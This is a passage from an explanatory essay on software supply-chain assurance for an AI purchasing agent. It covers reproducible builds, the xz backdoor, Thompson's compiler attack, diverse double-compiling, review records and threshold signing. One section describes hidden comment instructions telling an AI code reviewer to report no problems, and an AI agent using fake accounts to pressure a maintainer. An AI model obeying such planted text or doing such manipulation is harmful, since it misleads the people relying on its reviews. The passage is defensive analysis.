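Naming the hash would also give auditors more reason to be careful. An auditor's contract is normally with the operator, so a supplier whose prices leak may have no claim against the auditor. Both firms also say that their WhatsApp reviews can't be exhaustive. An auditor stays honest with outsiders mainly to protect its reputation, as Bakos Lang and colleagues say of Fastly and Cloudflare, whose contracts are with Meta, not WhatsApp's users. If somebody finds a backdoor in the purchasing agent a year later,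 an auditor whose report names no hash can say that the manufacturer added it after the audit. If the auditor had signed the hash of the audited image, anyone with a copy of that image could check whether the backdoor was already there.

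## Does a reproduced binary mean that anyone has reviewed the source?

No. The university group doesn't have to read any of the published source to confirm that the purchasing agent's image comes from it. If the source contains a backdoor, the group's copy of the image will contain it too, and the measurements will still match.

A rebuild can reveal that an intruder changed a program during compilation. Attackers did this at the software company SolarWinds in 2020, according to *Attestable builds*. They added code on the company's build server without changing the source repository, and customers in government and industry installed the altered updates. A rebuild can't reveal code that an attacker has put into the source itself, as somebody did in 2024 with xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include.

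### The xz backdoor

The attacker used the name Jia Tan and spent about three years making mostly legitimate contributions to xz. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, says that Jia Tan used several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting help, and so gained permission to change the code and publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then contained a backdoor that let anyone with a certain key run commands on a machine through ssh, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer.

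Jia Tan hid the backdoor in two places. Most of it was compiled code inside two files in the public repository that looked like test data. Developers need damaged and unusual files to test a compression program, so unreadable ones didn't look out of place. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, noted that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files.

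The second part was a change to a build script, which unpacked the hidden code during compilation and linked it into xz's library. This change was only in the release archives, the compressed bundles of source code that Jia Tan made and signed for each version. Anyone who compiled the code in the repository got a clean library, but many Linux distributions compiled the archives:

$$\text{build}(S_{\text{archive}}) = B_{\text{backdoor}}, \qquad \text{build}(S_{\text{repository}}) = B_{\text{clean}}.$$

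A rebuilder checking a distribution's xz package would have started from the same archive as the distribution and got the same backdoored library. The package did build reproducibly. Malka rebuilt xz from 17 snapshots of the NixOS distribution's package collection, taken between 2017 and 2023, and got identical files every time. Checking the archive's signature would not have exposed the backdoor either, because the signature was valid and the archive did come from a maintainer.

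Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because it was slow. He noticed that ssh logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. With the backdoored library, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to the xz library and at first suspected Debian's package, then found that the backdoor was in the project's own releases. By then the two backdoored releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions, but a faster backdoor might have spread much further.

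### Comparing the archive with the repository

Someone could have found the altered build script by comparing the archive's files with the repository's. One packager wrote on a Debian (2024) mailing list that he usually makes this comparison and had assumed that other packagers' tools did it too.

Checking a release archive against its repository is hard because legitimate archives often differ from their repositories. Maintainers add finished manual pages and configuration scripts so that users need fewer tools to compile the program. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, regards this as a feature. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) calls checking all these differences across a distribution "hard and boring work" and suggests that people spend the time on the source in the repository instead. The PostgreSQL database project has made its archives reproducible, so anyone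 can generate an archive from the repository and check that it matches the published one.

To allow for harmless differences, Malka compiled xz once from the archive and once from the repository, then compared the two libraries. If the extra files in the archive don't affect the program, the libraries should be identical.

With the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical at first, because the script activated the backdoor only when it detected a package build for Debian or an RPM-based distribution, and NixOS is neither. When Malka set the variable the script looked for, the libraries no longer matched. The one from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the other, and contained a function that investigators had already linked to the backdoor. So the comparison works only if the test build resembles the official build closely enough to trigger the malicious code.

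The university group can avoid the archive by starting from a commit in the manufacturer's repository. In the Debian mailing-list discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat objected that this wouldn't have stopped the xz attack, because the attacker would have put the build script in the repository too. Another participant replied that more developers build and test the repository version, so somebody might have noticed sooner. Developers are also used to questioning odd changes to a repository, even when the main author makes them.

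Jia Tan presumably had a reason to keep the script out of the repository. But the hidden code was in the repository's test files, where anyone could see it, and nobody questioned those files until Freund had traced the cause of the slow logins.

### Code that is in no source file

Even reading every line of the source may not be enough. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, explained how a compiler can add a backdoor that appears in no source code at all. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, used its C compiler as his example. The compiler is itself written in C, so each new version has to be compiled with an older one. The attack has three steps:

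1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles that program.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the resulting binary as the official compiler, and removes both changes from the source.

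The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the official binary gets another compromised compiler, which will put the secret password into the next login program it compiles. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they didn't write entirely themselves. He added that an attacker could do the same with an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode.

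Karger and Schell had described the idea about ten years earlier in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson also carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

A compromised compiler could recognise the part of the purchasing agent that handles prices and add the copying line there. A rebuild with the same compiler would still match, and an auditor would find nothing wrong in the source. Writing the agent in Python moves the problem to the Python interpreter, which also has to be compiled.

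### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's reply to Thompson is called diverse double-compiling, an idea that Henry Spencer first posted in 1998. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to find out whether the first one matches its source. Let *C* be the suspect compiler's binary, *s* its published source and *T* the second compiler, and write *c*(*s*, *X*) for the result of compiling *s* with compiler *X*. In the simplest case, where the developers used *C* to compile itself, the tester proceeds as follows:

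1. Compile *s* with *C* and check that the result is identical to *C*. If it isn't, the build isn't reproducible and the tester has to fix that first.
2. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, $C_1 = c(s, T)$.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with the new compiler, to get $C_2 = c(s, C_1)$.
4. Compare $C_2$ with *C*, bit for bit.

$C_1$ and *C* will be different files, because two compilers rarely translate a large program into the same machine instructions. But if *C* is a faithful translation of *s*, the two should behave the same way. Given the same source, they should produce the same output, so $C_2$ should equal *C*. The suspect compiler takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so it can't insert anything. If it contains hidden code, $C_2$ will lack that code and differ from *C*.

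If the developers built *C* with an older compiler, the tester uses the older compiler's source in step 2. In his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) proves formally that the method works under its assumptions. He also demonstrates it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large compiler in everyday use.

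The main assumption is that *T* and the computer it runs on contain no hidden code that affects this test. *T* may be slow, or even malicious in some other way. Wheeler recommends a compiler by different developers, preferably one much older than *C* and running on a different type of machine, so that an attacker would have had to compromise two unrelated projects. An honest compiler may fail the test unless *T* interprets the language as *s* requires, the compiler that *s* describes is deterministic, and the settings match.

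A successful test shows only that the compiler matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. Wheeler also describes an attacker who puts malicious code into version 2 of a compiler's source and removes it in version 3. If the developers compile version 3 with version 2, the malicious code can survive in the binary, and a reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 will miss it. He therefore recommends repeating the test for every release.

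Another approach is to start with almost no binary code. Malka describes how developers begin with a tiny program and use it to build a simple assembler, then a better one, and eventually a modern C compiler. The Guix project has reduced the starting program to 357 bytes, which a person can check by hand. Someone still has to read the source of every program built between that one and the compiler.

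Few customers will want to do any of this. Wheeler suggests that organisations many people trust could test compilers and publish the hashes of those that pass, and the university group could then insist on one of them. That would be a sensible precaution for the purchasing agent, but a manufacturer that wanted to steal prices would have easier options, because the image contains plenty of ordinary source code that nobody outside the company may ever have read.

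### How much code is there to read?

SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, had nearly 300,000 lines of Python by December 2025, according to LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025). At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, to read this program alone. Trail of Bits spent four engineer-weeks on code in its WhatsApp review, which at that speed would be enough to read about a tenth of SGLang.

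The rest of the image is much larger. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, although any one system uses only some of them. The inference program also relies on the Python interpreter, machine-learning libraries written largely in C++, and GPU software, much of which Nvidia supplies only as binaries. A rebuilder copies these binaries into the image unchanged, so they match even though hardly anyone outside Nvidia has seen their source.

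The code also changes quickly. Version 0.22.0 of vLLM, the inference server that both Tinfoil and Meta use, came out on 29 May 2026. It contained 459 changes from 230 contributors, 63 of them new to the project, according to the release notes from vLLM (2026). A review of the previous version would not cover those changes.

According to vLLM (2026), the project runs automatic tests on every proposed change, then measures speed and accuracy to catch problems the tests miss. These checks are best at finding bugs that break something. A line that copies a supplier's prices to a file changes no answers and takes almost no time, so it would probably pass all of them. A more noticeable backdoor might fail, since the one in xz was discovered because of a half-second delay.

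An attacker could also disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, collected 929 bugs from five inference programs and traced them to 28 types of cause. A reviewer who finds another bug in code with so many honest errors has little reason to suspect the person who wrote it.

The manufacturer could make the reviewers' job easier by using less code. SGLang's developers also publish a compact version, which they say has about 5,000 lines of Python. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read it in 25 hours. It has fewer features, and it still needs an operating system and GPU software. But if the purchasing agent needs only one model and a few functions, the manufacturer may not need the other 295,000 lines in the full version.

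### How much has a second person checked?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of a complete inference stack has been reviewed, but Imtiaz and Williams (2022) measured code review in the kind of packages it contains. For *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, they took about a thousand of the most downloaded packages from each of four public registries and examined up to ten recent updates of each. They traced every changed line to the project's repository and looked for signs that someone other than the line's author had checked it.

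| | All four registries | Python packages (PyPI) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changed code reviewed, median update | 27.2% | 52.7% |
| Updates with all changes reviewed | 11.0% | 24.3% |
| Updates with no changes reviewed | 36.5% | 30.0% |
| Updates with files missing from the repository | 20.1% | 34.3% |

The data are from 2021, and practice may have improved since. The test for a review was generous. About 40% of the changes counted as reviewed qualified only because one account wrote the change and another accepted it. The second person may have barely looked, and an attacker with several accounts could do both. But some changes that looked unreviewed were copies of changes that someone had already checked elsewhere in the project.

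The last row of the table concerns the gap that Jia Tan used. Most of the extra files in Python packages were probably harmless, and nearly half were automatically generated C and C++ header files, but 7.4% were compiled binaries. Imtiaz and Williams mention TensorFlow, a machine-learning library whose Python files are only an interface to an engine written in other languages. A reviewer who reads only the Python files in such a package hasn't seen the code that performs most of the computation.

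For packages written purely in Python, the repository is a good guide to what users install. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) tried to rebuild 10,449 releases of popular Python packages with two tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. Only 15.4% of Macaron's successful builds and 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's were identical to the published files. But when the researchers compared just the Python code, ignoring comments and formatting, they confirmed that it matched the repository for 83.9% and 93.8% of the builds. Many of the other differences were in descriptive files, such as one that records which tool made the package.

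These results leave out the packages that matter most for inference. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases because they contained compiled parts, which neither tool attempts to rebuild.

### Keeping a record of reviews

No single auditor can read everything, so reviewers have to share the work and keep a record of it. Rust programmers have two tools for this, cargo-vet and cargo-crev.

With Mozilla's cargo-vet, a project keeps a file of reviews next to its source code. Each entry names the reviewer, the package, the version and the standard applied, such as "safe to use in a finished product". An entry can also cover only the changes between two versions. If Alice has read version 1.0 of a package, and Bob has read the changes from 1.0 to 1.1 and from 1.1 to 1.2, the tool treats version 1.2 as reviewed. Because somebody has read every change, an attacker can't slip code into one version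 and remove it in the next.

A project can import reviews from organisations it trusts. It can also exempt packages that nobody has read yet, and those exemptions stay listed in a public file. The tool reports an error if a package has neither a review nor an exemption.

In cargo-crev, individuals sign their reviews, which include a hash of the package's contents and a note of how thoroughly they read it. They can also sign statements about which other reviewers they trust, and these statements form a web of trust. A user who trusts Alice can then accept reviews by people Alice trusts.

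Both tools are for Rust packages, whereas inference servers are written mainly in Python and C++. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes something similar for all the software in a TEE. Each reviewer would sign a certificate that identifies the reviewer and the component. Some certificates would cover a whole component, including its strengths, and others would describe a particular flaw. A reviewer who reported a flaw would issue a second certificate after assessing the developers' fix.

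A record of this kind is only as reliable as the review behind it. A careless reviewer can sign off on a package after a quick look, and neither tool can detect that.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read 300,000 lines far faster than a person can, so it could in principle check every release of the purchasing agent and every package inside it. How much a clean result is worth depends on how many backdoors the model finds. Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the review and *d* the share of backdoors that the model detects. Then

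$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean review}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If the supplier initially estimates a 10% chance that the code contains a backdoor and the model detects 80% of backdoors, a clean review lowers the estimate to about 2%. If the model detects only 20% of backdoors, a clean review lowers it only to about 8%.

The university group could estimate *d* by planting backdoors in copies of the code and counting how many the model finds. This estimate would probably be too optimistic for a determined attacker, who can run the same public model and keep rewriting a backdoor until the model misses it. An attacker could also hide instructions in the code's comments telling the model to report no problems.

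The group can make this harder by using several models and keeping its instructions to them secret. It can also recheck old releases whenever a better model appears, because the published source will still be available and an attacker can't test a backdoor against a model that doesn't exist yet.

An AI model working as an agent could also attack a software project much as Jia Tan did, by submitting malicious code and using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

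### What a review statement has to name

Audit reports usually name a commit, according to *Attestable builds*, but a commit doesn't determine the binary by itself. To join up with a rebuild, a review statement has to name four things:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Commit | The reviewer and the rebuilder use different source code |
| Dependencies, each with its version and hash | The build fetches a package that nobody has reviewed |
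| Build recipe, including compiler and settings | A script or compiler adds code that appears only in the official build |
| Resulting measurement | The client can't connect the review with the running service |

A version number doesn't reliably identify the commit a release was built from. Dietrich and White describe how two tools, OSS Rebuild and Macaron, chose different commits for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python package for testing. OSS Rebuild used the commit tagged with that version. Macaron used the commit that had started the release process, which was named in a signed record of the build. The freezegun developers' system changed the version number only after that commit, so Macaron built version 1.5.1 instead. The researchers saw no sign of an attack, and Macaron's developers have since fixed the problem. The tools chose different repositories or commits for 186 (3.7%) of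 the 5,066 releases that both could build. Some of these differences were harmless, for instance because a project had moved to a new address.

The reviewer and the rebuilder don't have to be the same party. The manufacturer could list the commit, dependencies and build recipe in one file, whose hash is *q*. An auditor who has read the code signs a statement that names *q*. The university group follows the recipe and signs a statement that *q* produces the measurement *h*. The supplier's server then accepts the service if

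$$\text{reviewed}(q) \;\wedge\; \text{rebuilt}(q, h) \;\wedge\; m(B) = h.$$

The auditor doesn't have to compile anything, and the group doesn't have to read the code. If the two worked from different source code or settings, their values of *q* won't match and the server won't send the prices.

The auditor's statement should also identify which components on the list somebody has read. For the purchasing agent, the auditor might read all of the manufacturer's own code and the inference server, rely on other people's signed reviews for 40 packages, and list the kernel and the GPU software as unread. The supplier could then decide whether to accept those gaps.

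A statement like this can't cover flaws that people discover later. *Transparency has value*, a blog post about confidential computing in the cloud, suggests adding a "heartbeat", a short-lived, signed list of the known vulnerabilities in each version. An update from 1.0 to 1.1 may introduce a bug, so the newest version isn't always the safest. With a current list, the supplier's server could reject 1.1 and still accept 1.0, even though an auditor had signed for both.

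## How many signers are enough, and when are they independent?

The university group that rebuilds the purchasing agent could make a mistake, lose its signing key to an intruder or take a bribe. If the supplier's server relies on this group alone, any of these could expose the supplier's prices. The supplier could instead name five rebuilders and accept a hash only if at least three of them have signed it. This is called a threshold endorsement. With *n* named parties and a threshold of *k*, the set of acceptable hashes is

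$$R = \{\,h : \text{at least } k \text{ of the } n \text{ parties have signed } h\,\}.$$

An attacker has to corrupt or deceive three rebuilders, and the manufacturer can still release an update when two others are unavailable.

### Separate signatures or a joint one

Here, a multi-signature means that each rebuilder signs with its own key and the supplier's server counts the valid signatures. The server can identify the signers, so it can leave out a rebuilder that the supplier no longer trusts. Each supplier can also set its own threshold, such as three or four signatures. If the hash turns out to be bad, everyone knows who vouched for it.

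In a threshold signature, the rebuilders hold shares of one private key, and any three of them can jointly produce a single signature. The server needs only one public key and one ordinary signature check. But the signature looks the same whichever three signed, so it can't be used to identify who vouched for a bad hash. The server also can't choose its own threshold or verify how the shares were created. If the manufacturer generated the key and handed out the shares, it could have kept the whole key and be able to sign alone.

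In *Threshold signing for releases*, laanwj (2021) wanted to stop signing releases of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running a Bitcoin node, with a key that only laanwj held, and suggested spreading the job over several people. Ideally, users would still check the result with the same standard program. Another developer replied that collecting separate signatures would be easier, but that each user would then have to decide whose signatures to count and how many to require. The project now publishes separate signatures.

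*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017), a design for software updates, combines features of both methods. A group of servers produces one compact signature, which a client can check with little more work than an ordinary one. The signature also records whether any servers were offline or refused to sign.

### The chance that a bad hash gets through

Suppose somebody submits the hash of an image that copies prices, and each of the *n* rebuilders signs it with probability *p*, because it is corrupt or because somebody has deceived it. If the rebuilders fail independently, the chance that the bad hash gets at least *k* signatures is

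$$F = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

A high threshold also has a cost, because honest rebuilders are sometimes late. The same formula gives the chance that a good hash gets enough signatures in time, if *p* now stands for the probability that a rebuilder signs on time. For five rebuilders, each with a 10% chance of signing a bad hash and a 90% chance of signing a good one on time, the results are:

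| Signatures required | Bad hash accepted | Good hash accepted on time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | over 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how often rebuilders sign bad hashes, but they show why a middle threshold is attractive. Requiring one signature from any of five rebuilders is worse than relying on a single rebuilder, because the attacker can pick the weakest of the five. Requiring all five signatures would delay two releases in five.

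A smaller group can also work. The program that rebuilds packages for Debian and Arch Linux has supported a rule of this kind since its September 2025 release. kpcyrd (2025), in *rebuilderd v0.25.0*, describes a user who picks three parties, trusts them not to collude, and accepts a package once two confirm that they reproduced it. With the same probabilities, this rule would accept a bad hash in 2.8% of cases and a good one on time in 97%.

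### When several signers fail together

The condition that the parties don't collude is crucial, and deliberate collusion isn't the only way to break it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that one event, such as an attack on a tool they all use, deceives all five rebuilders at once. Write *s* for this probability. The chance of accepting a bad hash becomes

$$F' = s + (1-s)\,F.$$

For three of five, this is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 2.8%, more than three times the earlier figure. Most of the risk now comes from the shared cause, which a higher threshold doesn't reduce. Requiring all five signatures would lower the total only to 2.0%, and hiring four more rebuilders and requiring five of nine would lower it to 2.1%. The supplier would do better to keep its three-of-five rule and halve the shared risk, which would lower the total to 1.8%.

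The supplier should therefore look for anything that its rebuilders have in common:

| Shared cause | How it could affect several rebuilders | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | It adds the price-copying line to every rebuild | Someone tests it against an unrelated compiler |
| Package mirror | It serves everyone the same altered library | The build pins each library's hash |
| Build container | It includes an altered tool | Each rebuilder sets up its own |
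| Paymaster | The manufacturer presses everyone it pays to sign without checking | Clients choose and pay some of the rebuilders |
| Jurisdiction | One court orders several rebuilders to sign | The rebuilders work in different countries |

The compiler is the hardest of these to vary. Rebuilders get identical files only if they all use the same compiler version, so the method itself creates this shared cause. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue* explains that Bitcoin Core's builders all use identical compilers and libraries, so their hashes would match even if one of those compilers were malicious, though it also calls reproducible builds the antidote to Thompson's compiler attack. Nikitin and colleagues' design assumes that enough of the parties who rebuild the software are honest and use a trustworthy compiler.

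Google's Project Oak shows that who runs a build can matter even when the machines are separate. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, Oak builds its software both on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and on Google Cloud. An intruder would have to break into both services to alter both builds. But for a client that distrusts Google, only the GitHub build comes from outside the company.

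Rebuilders can also fail together when some of them sign without rebuilding. Honest rebuilds all produce the same hash, so a signer can copy the hash from someone else's statement undetected. If two of the supplier's five rebuilders always copy a third, an attacker who deceives the third gets three signatures. The chance of accepting a bad hash is then 10%, the same as with a single rebuilder.

The supplier could make copying harder by having the rebuilders commit to their results before they reveal them. Rebuilder *i* first publishes

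$$c_i = H(h_i \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hash it obtained and $r_i$ is a long random number. Once all five have published their values, each reveals $h_i$ and $r_i$, and anyone can check them against $c_i$. A copier would have had nothing to copy in the first round, as long as the manufacturer also kept its own hash back until then. The method doesn't stop two rebuilders from sharing a result privately.

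Shared tools can also stop everyone from signing. In January 2026, Bitcoin Core's developers had to patch a tool that handles signatures for Windows programs, as recorded in *Guix builds fail after 2026*. That April, several people reported in *Fix guix build and rc4* that a test version of release 31.0 wouldn't build. If all five of the supplier's rebuilders depend on one broken recipe, the 99% in the table is far too high, and a threshold of one is no easier to reach than a threshold of five.

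### Bitcoin Core's builders

Anyone can rebuild Bitcoin Core and publish a signed result. The builders use Guix, a package manager that sets up the same build environment on different computers. Bitcoin Core keeps the results in a public repository, with a separate folder for each signer and version. The builders first compile the programs and sign their hashes. The project then adds the signatures that Windows and macOS expect, and the builders sign the hashes of the finished files.

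Eight people had signed Bitcoin Core 30.2 by the time the project published it, according to *bitcoin*, 0xb10c's change to the program's NixOS package. The project has since released version 32.1, in late October 2026. Bitcoin Magazine says "dozens of independent builders" arrive at the same official programs, and more people may sign after publication. But a user who installs a release on the first day can only count the signatures that exist by then.

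The NixOS package required a signature from every active builder on its list. The list named six builders, but one was already switched off because they hadn't signed the previous release. Two of the other five didn't sign version 30.2 in time, so 0xb10c switched them off too, leaving three. This kept the package up to date but made the list depend on who had signed. If the supplier dropped every rebuilder that failed to sign, an attacker who had deceived only one rebuilder could eventually get a bad hash accepted. A fixed rule, such as requiring signatures from any three of the six, would have accepted version 30.2 without a change to the list.

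Bitcoin Core leaves the choice of signers to its users. In *Stop the GPG verification madness*, a discussion from 2022, laanwj rejected a short list of well-known, trusted signers and said users had to decide for themselves. The project's *Download* page recommends choosing a few people from the list of builders and checking that enough of them have signed. The project also provides a script that counts signatures, and the script's guide, *Verify Binaries*, gives an example that requires at least ten good ones. A user who applied that rule to version 30.2 would have had to wait for more people to sign.

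The choice of names matters because anyone can sign. One person could create ten keys and use them to meet a threshold of ten alone. The script therefore distinguishes valid signatures by keys the user trusts from those by strangers, according to *contrib*, the change that introduced this check. For the same reason, the supplier should name its rebuilders and make sure each key belongs to a different organisation.

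It is harder to judge how independent the builders are. Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* describes rebuilding version 31.0 in April 2026, and puts the time at four to eight hours on an eight-core machine. The guide sets up the build container from a recipe by fanquake, one of the eight people who signed version 30.2. Anyone who follows it therefore shares a possible point of failure with fanquake and the guide's other readers. The guide also tells builders to copy their private signing key into the container and enter their passphrase there. A container built from a tampered recipe could alter the build and steal the key, so a rebuilder of the purchasing agent should compile on one machine and sign on another.

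After a builder submits results, a program posts a table that compares them with everyone else's, using one symbol for a missing hash and others for a mismatch. A plain threshold ignores this distinction. If three of the supplier's rebuilders sign the same hash and two haven't replied, the server can reasonably go ahead. If the other two rebuilt the image and got a different hash, somebody should find out why before the supplier sends any prices. The supplier could set its server to stop whenever a named rebuilder signs a report of a mismatch. That would let a single careless or malicious rebuilder block a good release, so the supplier would also need a person who can investigate the report and overrule it.

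### Who can change the list of signers?

A threshold offers little protection if the manufacturer can replace the signers. If three of five rebuilders must sign, for example, the manufacturer could replace all five with its own employees and get the three signatures from them.

The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, deals with this by giving keys different roles. The keys for the "targets" role sign the list of files that clients may install. The "root" keys decide which keys hold the other roles. Each role has its own threshold, and a client counts at most one signature from each key. The client receives the root keys with the software, so an attacker can't simply send it new ones.

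According to *Some questions about TUF*, a 2020 mailing-list exchange, the choice of threshold depends on how important the role is for security, and the root and targets roles should both have one. *Signing Keys*, the guide to RSTUF, a service built on TUF, gives an example with five root keys, of which two are enough for later changes.

The supplier should require at least as many signatures to change the list of signers as to accept a hash. Suppose it requires three signatures on each hash but lets anyone with two root keys change the list. An attacker who has two root keys can then appoint three new signers and get any hash accepted, so the real threshold is two. The supplier should also hold some of the root keys itself.

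If attackers steal fewer root keys than the threshold, the owners of the remaining keys can replace the stolen ones. If the attackers reach the threshold, The Update Framework advises assuming that they have already installed malware on the affected machines, and says that a safe recovery is nearly impossible.

The specification also forbids online keys, which a program uses automatically, for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. This rule is awkward for rebuilders, because a server that automatically rebuilds every release will normally sign the results automatically too. Nikitin and colleagues accept online keys for their servers but keep root keys offline, which the developers can use to appoint new servers after a break-in. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls a client's network connection could block news of the new servers, so the client would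 keep trusting the old ones.

### Counting rebuilders and auditors separately

Rebuilders can stand in for one another because they all confirm the same fact, that the published source compiles to a certain image. An auditor confirms that the source contains no flaw the auditor could find. A rule that counts both kinds of signature together can fail badly, because rebuilders alone could satisfy it without any auditor having checked the source.

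Suppose the supplier names three rebuilders and two auditors and accepts any three signatures. If the manufacturer hides a backdoor in the published source, all three rebuilders will sign, and the server will accept the hash even if both auditors have found the backdoor and refused to sign.

The rule also weakens the protection against tampering during the build. If an intruder adds the price-copying line during compilation, the two auditors may honestly approve the clean source. The attacker then needs only one of the three rebuilders, and the chance of getting at least one is

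$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

If the supplier required two of the three rebuilders regardless of the auditors, the chance would fall to 2.8%.

The supplier should therefore set a separate threshold for each fact. Let *q* again be the hash of the file that lists the source, dependencies and build recipe, and *h* the resulting measurement. With thresholds $k_A$ for auditors and $k_R$ for rebuilders, the server accepts the service if

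$$\#\{\text{auditors who signed } q\} \ge k_A \;\wedge\; \#\{\text{rebuilders who signed } (q, h)\} \ge k_R \;\wedge\; m(B) = h.$$

One organisation may both review the source code and compile it, as outside reviewers do at the most demanding levels of the *Transparency Framework*. This ensures that its two statements are about the same code, but if the organisation is corrupt, both may be false.

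Counting signatures works less well for auditors than for rebuilders. If one auditor finds a backdoor and two others miss it, the majority is wrong. A finding that others can confirm should block the hash, however many clean reports there are. A second auditor may add more than a fourth or fifth rebuilder, because auditors look in different places. The two firms that examined WhatsApp's service found 42 flaws between them, but only seven were found by both.

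CHAINIAC separates the two kinds of approval. Developers check the source code and sign a hash covering the source and the finished programs. A group of servers then confirms that enough developers have signed. Some servers, called build verifiers, also compile the source and compare the result with the developers' programs. Clients accept a release only if it has enough approvals at each stage. The servers also record every release in a public log, and their signatures guard against split views as witnesses' signatures do for a transparency log.

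Nikitin and colleagues tested the rebuilding on 127 packages that Debian had listed as reproducible. Twenty produced a different hash from the published one, so even a careful group of rebuilders might have had to withhold its signature from about one package in six. Each server needed 5 to 30 minutes of processor time per package, and the researchers estimated that a $10-a-month server could keep up with Debian's security updates, about eight packages a day. Rebuilding an AI service's image would take longer, but five rebuilders would still cost far less than one audit.

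CHAINIAC gives the supplier less help in choosing signers. The design lets the developers decide how to review the code, and they also choose the servers. Nikitin and colleagues recommend that trustworthy, independent parties run the servers in different places, but a dishonest manufacturer of the purchasing agent has an incentive to choose servers run by its friends. The supplier could insist on choosing some of the rebuilders itself, as Bitcoin Core's users do.

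### Approval on a blockchain

Operators of AI services can also keep *R* in a smart contract, a blockchain program whose records anyone can read. Phala's dstack, the platform for running applications in TEEs, supports this. Its key service can withhold an application's secret keys unless the application's hash is on the contract's list. The account that controls the list may belong to one person, to a group that needs *k* signatures, or to another contract that counts votes.

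Like a transparency log, such a contract gives every supplier the same list. It also records which accounts approved each hash and can enforce the threshold, so an engineer at the manufacturer can't add a hash alone.

The contract can check only that the right accounts signed, not whether their owners compiled the code, read it, or signed just because a colleague asked them to. The Update Framework has the same limitation, since it treats the files it distributes as opaque and counts signatures without checking what the signers did. Bitcoin Core's builders at least publish hashes that they say they obtained by compiling the source, and anyone who repeats the build can challenge a false claim.

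If three of the manufacturer's managers control the contract, their approval is the operator's own endorsement, recorded publicly. Most holders of a cryptocurrency have no reason to spend hours on a rebuild, and someone who owns more than half of the coins may be able to decide a vote alone, even though a vote among holders may look more independent than the managers' approval. Before counting such approvals towards its threshold, the supplier should ask who controls each account, who can replace the signers, and whether each approval comes with a signed statement naming the commit, the build recipe and the measurement the signer obtained.

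## Can closed code be vouched for without being shown?

Anyone who rebuilds the purchasing agent needs its source code, but the manufacturer may not want to publish it. The code might contain negotiating rules that suppliers would like to read. The manufacturer could let a human auditor read the code under a confidentiality agreement, but outsiders still couldn't check that the running image was built from that code. Several researchers have tried to solve this problem by having trusted hardware sign a record of what happened to the secret code.

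### Attesting properties instead of hashes

The supplier wants the agent to keep prices inside the TEE. Many different programs would do that, so the hash itself doesn't matter to the supplier. Two papers from 2004 proposed attesting a program's properties directly.

In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz objected that lists of approved hashes soon become unmanageable. If users can install ten patches in any combination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of the program. They wanted to run applications on a trusted language interpreter, such as the one for Java. Compiled Java code keeps much of its original structure, so the interpreter can analyse it and also monitor it as it runs. A client could have the interpreter check whether a program uses only a restricted interface for files and network connections, or send its own analysis code and get back a signed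 result. But the client still has to check the interpreter and everything beneath it by hash.

Sadeghi and Stüble worried in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that companies would use hashes to shut out competitors, for instance by accepting only a few mainstream operating systems and rejecting Linux. In their scheme, a trusted third party examines a configuration and signs a certificate that it has a certain property, such as compliance with privacy law. A computer can then prove that it has a certified configuration without revealing which one. They wanted any misconduct by the third party to be detectable, but both sides still have to trust the third party.

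Imamura points out that such a certificate proves only that the certifier signed it, not that anyone inspected the code. Later versions of the scheme removed the certifier from the protocol, but somebody still had to inspect every configuration on an agreed list. If the code is secret, the supplier can't do this inspection itself.

### Compiling secret code in a TEE

*Attestable builds* proposes compiling a program inside a TEE, which signs a record of what went in and what came out. A build proceeds roughly like this:

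1. A cloud server starts a fresh TEE from a public image, which contains the compilers and a small supervising program.
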